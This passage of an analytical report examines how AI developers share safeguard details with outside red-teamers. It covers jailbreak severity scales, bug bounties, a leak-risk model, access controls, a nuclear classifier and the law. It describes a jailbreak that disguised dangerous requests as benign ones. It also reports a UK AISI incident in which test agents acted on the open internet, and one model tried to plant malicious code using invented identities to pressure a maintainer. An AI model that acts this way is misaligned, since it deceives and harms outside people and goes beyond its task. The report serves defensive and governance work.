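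- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

The sum sets the minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if a narrow trick exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but it can't lower it.

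Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that lets a model do the same thing today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The moving baseline is sensible, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that reproduces a free tool. But when one company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models get lower severity ratings. Ratings could therefore fall across the industry because safeguards had become weaker.

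Discoverability scores zero if the technique takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The second condition gives researchers credit for discretion, but it makes the rating depend on the reporter's behaviour as well as the flaw. An easy trick that one honest person reports privately is still easy for a dishonest person to find. Anthropic also gives the top score to any technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. It doesn't explain which rule takes priority when both apply, as they would to a three-word prompt in a confidential report.

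The scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique has no capability gain and rates CJS-0, however easy it is to use, but on the NSA's view it could rate near the top. The scale does show which experiment is missing, namely running the technique on targets that weaker models can't handle to see whether it still works.

### The industry version

Anthropic called its scale an early draft, and a broader one followed in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers have agreed to share jailbreaks, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that also has four parts. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds the two documents strikingly similar, though it has no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member, shaped the new one. The wording has changed in ways that matter for testers:

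| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level help with severe consequences | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Top score for breadth | Many distinct targets or attack types | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without a redesign |
| Zero for ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter's silence | Very high computing costs, specialised infrastructure, or elevated access |
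| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Each part of the new framework has a score from zero to three, and the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change the result. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero, using ordinary policies and ratings.

As Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero on the discovery scale no longer depends on the reporter's silence, which removes the oddity in Anthropic's draft. It depends instead on elevated access, such as a privileged account that a company gives an invited tester. A briefed red team's finding would therefore score zero if the team needed its special access to make it. That is fair as long as the access really was necessary. But a developer could also use the rule to play down a bypass that an outsider would have found a week later, so the developer would need some evidence of how much the access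 helped.

The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and lists OpenAI among its members. In July, Techzine noted that OpenAI was not among Anthropic's named partners, and worried that one company was writing rules for the whole industry to its own advantage. The Forum's involvement addresses OpenAI's absence better than it addresses the worry about one company setting the rules, since Chinese developers, whom Techzine expected to ignore any such framework, still have little reason to adopt it.

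### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Alongside the rules, Anthropic started a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's two announcements of the programme mention neither an application nor an NDA, though its biological bounty requires both. Researchers can report what they find on the ordinary product, including jailbreaks they find by accident. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, calls this a big change in the standing of jailbreak research and points out that ChatGPT's general bug bounty still excludes jailbreaks.

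Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it confirms the severity. It promises no comparable deadlines for less severe jailbreaks, and neither announcement exempts researchers from account bans while they test.

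An open programme needs public rules more than a closed one does. Vetted participants in the biological bounty get a list of forbidden questions. A member of the public who writes in about Fable 5 has no such list. Without the published categories, they would have to guess whether the model was allowed to write a vulnerability report or its safeguards had failed. Many would guess wrong, and Anthropic's staff would have to read all of their submissions.

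### What the published line gives each side

Had the categories been public in June, an official reading the Amazon report could have seen that Anthropic tolerated most of the vulnerability finding but not the exploit code. Critics can also use the list to hold the company to its own standard, and penetration testers can see in advance that Fable 5 will refuse most of the job.

Attackers can also read the list and learn which kinds of work Anthropic treats as innocent, and so which kinds are worth imitating. This is a real drawback, because many harmful and harmless security tasks look alike, and the Amazon technique was to present a dangerous request as a benign one. But the researchers did this before Anthropic had published the categories. Probing would also have revealed where the line was eventually, so publication mainly spares attackers some attempts and the flags those attempts would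 have triggered.

The list also reveals little technical knowledge. Competent criminals already know that ransomware and backdoors are useful. A comparably detailed list for biological weapons would reveal much more, so the Fable 5 case is a good precedent for publishing cyber rules but not biology rules.

Published rules also go out of date. By September, Fable 5.1 let users search for vulnerabilities more freely, so a researcher working from the July list could have reported permitted behaviour as a bypass. Anthropic had warned that the classifiers might change. Dating each version of the rules and stating which model it applies to would help.

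The best available evidence of how publication affected the safeguards is a test that FAR.AI released on 29 July, several weeks after the relaunch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Publishing the categories evidently didn't make Fable 5 easy to break. The test can't rule out a smaller effect, because it has no result for Fable 5 from before publication. Results also depend on the attacker. UK AISI, for example, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards.

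## Limiting the damage if details leak

Briefing testers helps a developer find weaknesses sooner, but every person it briefs is another possible source of a leak. A simple rule can weigh the two. Let B be the harm the developer avoids by finding weaknesses earlier, p the chance that the details leak while they are still valid, and C the extra harm a leak would cause. Disclosure is worthwhile when

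$$B > p\,C$$

If each of n people has the same independent chance q of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose q is 0.1%, an invented figure. Briefing ten institute staff then gives a p of about 1%, so the developer should brief them unless a leak would do more than about 100 times the harm that the earlier finds prevent. Briefing 500 bounty participants gives a p of about 39%, which lowers the limit to about 2.5 times. The table shows this limit, the largest ratio of C to B at which disclosure is still worthwhile, for other values.

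| Chance that each person leaks | 10 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

Nobody has published a real value for q, but for a small group the rule often gives the same answer across a wide range of guesses for q.

In the example of the invented attacker with 800 flags, a leak to every attacker raised the remaining risk from about 12% to about 50% of the risk without safeguards. If the details stay valid for three months, C is about 9% of a year's unprotected risk. For B, suppose the briefing has a one in five chance of catching a universal jailbreak that attackers would otherwise have used for a month. With no working safeguards, that month would add about 7% of a year's unprotected risk, so B is a fifth of that, or about 1.5%. C is then roughly six times B, so the developer should brief the ten staff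 but not the 500 participants.

The test only compares briefing a group with briefing nobody, so a group that passes may not be the best choice. Suppose C is 20 units of harm, ten experts would prevent 10 units, and adding 490 bounty participants would raise this to 12. Briefing all 500 passes the test, since 12 is more than 39% of 20, but the net benefit is about 4 units, compared with 9.8 for briefing only the ten experts. The developer should choose the group with the largest B − pC.

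It should also do the calculation separately for each item. It can share sample rubrics with hundreds of people, for example, but sharing a ban threshold with even a small team could fail the test.

### What the rule leaves out

Theft from the tester's own systems is the largest omission. A burglar who copies the briefing from an institute's server doesn't need any of its staff to be careless or dishonest. If s is the chance of such a theft, then

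$$p = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - q)^n$$

If s is 2%, p for the ten staff rises from 1% to about 3%, and the limit falls from 100 to 34. Halving the team to five would only lower p to 2.5%. For small expert teams, securing the systems that hold the briefing can therefore matter more than reducing the number of people who read it.

In this rule, q also depends on how long the details must stay secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking over three months, the chance that at least one of the same ten people leaks over three years is about 11%, even without theft, and the limit falls to about 9 people. Thresholds rarely stay valid for three years, but the dangerous steps named in a biological weapons policy do.

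Disclosure looks riskier than it is when an assessment leaves out certain factors. Attackers may already have worked out part of the design by probing, and they would learn nothing new if that part leaked. A developer that notices a leak quickly can change the leaked details before many people use them. A leak may also reach only a competitor or a journalist rather than an attacker.

Companies and the public may also disagree about B and C. A company will include lost trade secrets and embarrassment in C, while much of B goes to people who would otherwise have been victims of misuse and may not be its customers. The company will therefore tend to favour secrecy more than the public would.

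### Ways that shared material has escaped

The Royal United Services Institute's framework for secure outside access lists several leaks of shared material. Hurel and colleagues developed it through consultations and three workshops in late 2025, involving 39 experts in total. Google supported the project. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators.

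In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder publicly accessible that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to take large volumes of its customers' data. These cases show that a safeguard design could realistically leak through approved recipients, careless contractors or stolen logins, although none of them involved one. Hurel and colleagues caution that companies disclose few incidents and that some of the threats in the framework are still theoretical, so the cases can't provide a value for p.

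The framework rates evaluation data and results "high" for accidental exposure, and attackers may want a red team's report more than the design documents. The report therefore needs at least as much protection as the briefing.

### Controls and what they cost

Hurel and colleagues divide their controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and make the developer responsible for every technical control. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for all the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones. This split works better for model access than for briefings, because the developer can't withdraw what a tester has read and has to rely on the tester's habits and on contracts.

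The figures below use the earlier invented numbers to show how much a few improvements would help. They assume that the institute's staff keep the briefing on one shared system with a 2% chance of theft, and that bounty participants have no shared system.

| Improvement | Limit for ten institute staff | Limit for 500 bounty participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 2.5 |
| Vetting halves each person's chance of leaking | 40 | 4.5 |
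| Better security halves the chance of theft | 50 | 2.5 |
| Details go out of date twice as fast | 67 | 4.5 |
| Early detection halves the harm of a leak | 67 | 5.1 |

None of these brings the large group close to the small one. They are also guesses about how well controls work, since neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues measured that. Charnock and colleagues argue that the risks can "likely" be managed because other industries already use similar safeguards for outside reviewers. The argument is reasonable but untested for AI safeguards.

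**Vetting** usually means screening people before they get access. Hurel and colleagues also want developers to assess an evaluator's security first, because details can be stolen from an honest evaluator. Screening is better at identifying dishonest people than careless ones. It also takes time and excludes some of the anonymous jailbreakers whose skills developers most want.

**Least privilege** means giving each person only the information their task requires. A tester who is attacking the input classifier doesn't need the ban rules. The developer could go further and divide the design between teams, so that one leak exposes only part of it. But some weaknesses come from how the parts work together, as with Anthropic's output classifier, which did not receive the question. If the developer divides the design, at least one team therefore needs to see all of it.

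Time limits work best on accounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues add regular checks for dormant accounts, since an attacker can use a forgotten login long after the test. Contracts can also require testers to destroy documents and transcripts.

**Supervised access** keeps the documents with the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe on-site reading rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' own devices, all of which other industries use. A reading room works well for a long safeguards report or a biological content policy, but poorly for daily red-teaming, because testers need to check the policy each time they get an ambiguous answer. Testers could instead work on the developer's systems through a connection that blocks downloads. Charnock and colleagues warn that company staff have to run all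 this, and that those who know how may not have the time.

**Logging** records who opened which file and what they did with it. It can deter a dishonest tester and, after a leak, help narrow down the source and show which details the developer has to replace. But the logs of a safeguard test also contain every successful attack, so they need as much protection as the final report. Testers may reasonably object if the developer can watch their methods live, because it could block an attack before they have finished measuring it.

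**Disclosure in stages** starts with public information and adds details only when the testers have stopped making progress. This shortens the time that testers hold the most sensitive items. If the early stages find enough serious weaknesses, the developer may not need to reveal those items until it has fixed the weaknesses. Staging also shows roughly how much each item helped the testers. It takes time, though, so a team with one week before a launch should probably get everything it needs on the first day.

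**Changing the details after a test** reduces C directly. Moving every threshold slightly takes little work and makes the testers' figures out of date, but the usable range is narrow, which limits the protection. The developer should then rerun the testers' successful attacks, because the product on sale differs slightly from the one they tested. Rewriting a policy or retraining a classifier gives more protection but needs a larger retest.

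**Redacted public reports** let outsiders learn from a test without seeing the attacks. A developer can publish the type of weakness, what it let a user do, how many hours it took to find, and whether the fix worked. It can also list the kinds of information the testers had, which reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

### AISI's own security failure

UK AISI is among the best-informed outside testers, and in July 2026 it discovered a serious gap in its own security. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. In ten of them, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The worst attempt came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

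AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents didn't try to break into AISI's other systems, and the report doesn't mention any leak of safeguard details. The incident is still relevant to leaks because data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't flag it until 28 July. AISI then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

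A confidential briefing stored on a machine like that could have leaked the same way. AISI uses automated software to develop attacks on safeguards, and an agent doing this would be more useful if it could read the design details. But an agent with both the briefing and open internet access could also leak those details, and no vetting process or NDA covers agents.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

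- tighter controls on internet access, which AISI had already used in its other evaluations
- monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope
- a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task

AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work, though it describes the changes as a first phase. The first two changes would also make it harder for a person or an agent to remove confidential documents from the test systems. So far, the evidence that they work comes from AISI itself. It said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

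The pause in AISI's riskiest tests also kept it from finding the weaknesses those tests would have exposed. Strong controls therefore protect B as well as reducing p.

### The nuclear classifier

Governments that help developers face the same problem, because some of what they know is more dangerous than any classifier design. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted Claude to recognise people seeking help with such weapons. The knowledge this requires is largely secret, and most Anthropic staff couldn't lawfully see it.

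NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic reports that the agency then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that permitted sharing. Anthropic built a classifier from the list, while the government kept the secrets behind the indicators.

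Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts generated using examples from NNSA. It sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Those figures imply that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts in total, for example, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4%. The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic, flagging conversations that were only about the news after events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A further step that summarises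 several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

Anthropic's red teamers gave the classifier an unplanned test when they sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. It flagged the prompts, which shows that it could recognise such prompts outside the artificial set. This is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker, because the red teamers had no reason to try to evade a classifier they didn't know about. Anthropic's account doesn't describe NNSA trying to evade the finished classifier either.

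Sharing something derived from a secret, instead of the secret itself, is the part of the method that transfers best to safeguard testing. A developer could describe to a large group of testers the kinds of request a classifier should catch, and share the full policy only with a small group. It could also have the larger group submit doubtful answers and return a verdict on each, much as NNSA checked the labels. The verdicts would gradually reveal the policy, so the developer would have to limit how many each tester could request.

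The indicators can leak too. Someone who had the list would learn what to avoid mentioning, but not how to build a weapon. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers. Sharing the indicators with another company increases the chance of a leak, but it also helps protect that company's products.

### What the law requires

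The EU has gone furthest towards a duty to inform outside testers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess those risks and carry out adversarial testing. The Code of Practice for these models turns these duties into commitments for companies that sign it. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

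This wording can be read in different ways. A signatory could accept that testers need to know which classifiers it runs and still refuse to reveal the thresholds or ban rules. An evaluator could reply that nobody can judge whether a ban would stop an attacker without knowing when the developer bans people. The code is clearer about publication, and lets signatories remove details from their public summaries if those details would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

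California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly governs what developers tell the public. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators or to show them any specific information.

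Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, builds on the Californian model.

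The Californian redaction rule would also work well between developers and testers. A company that withholds its ban rules from a red team could tell the team so in writing and explain why. The testers could then say in their report that they had not assessed the bans, and a regulator could later ask for the full documents. Without this notice, testers may not know that anything is missing.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on developers' goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to establish good practice with them that could later inform formal standards.

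Goodwill from the companies may not be enough, because other governments can also block access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated news report, says that the US administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic reportedly didn't give AISI the latest version of its Mythos model or explain why. In October 2026, after talks between the two governments, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI could again test models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".
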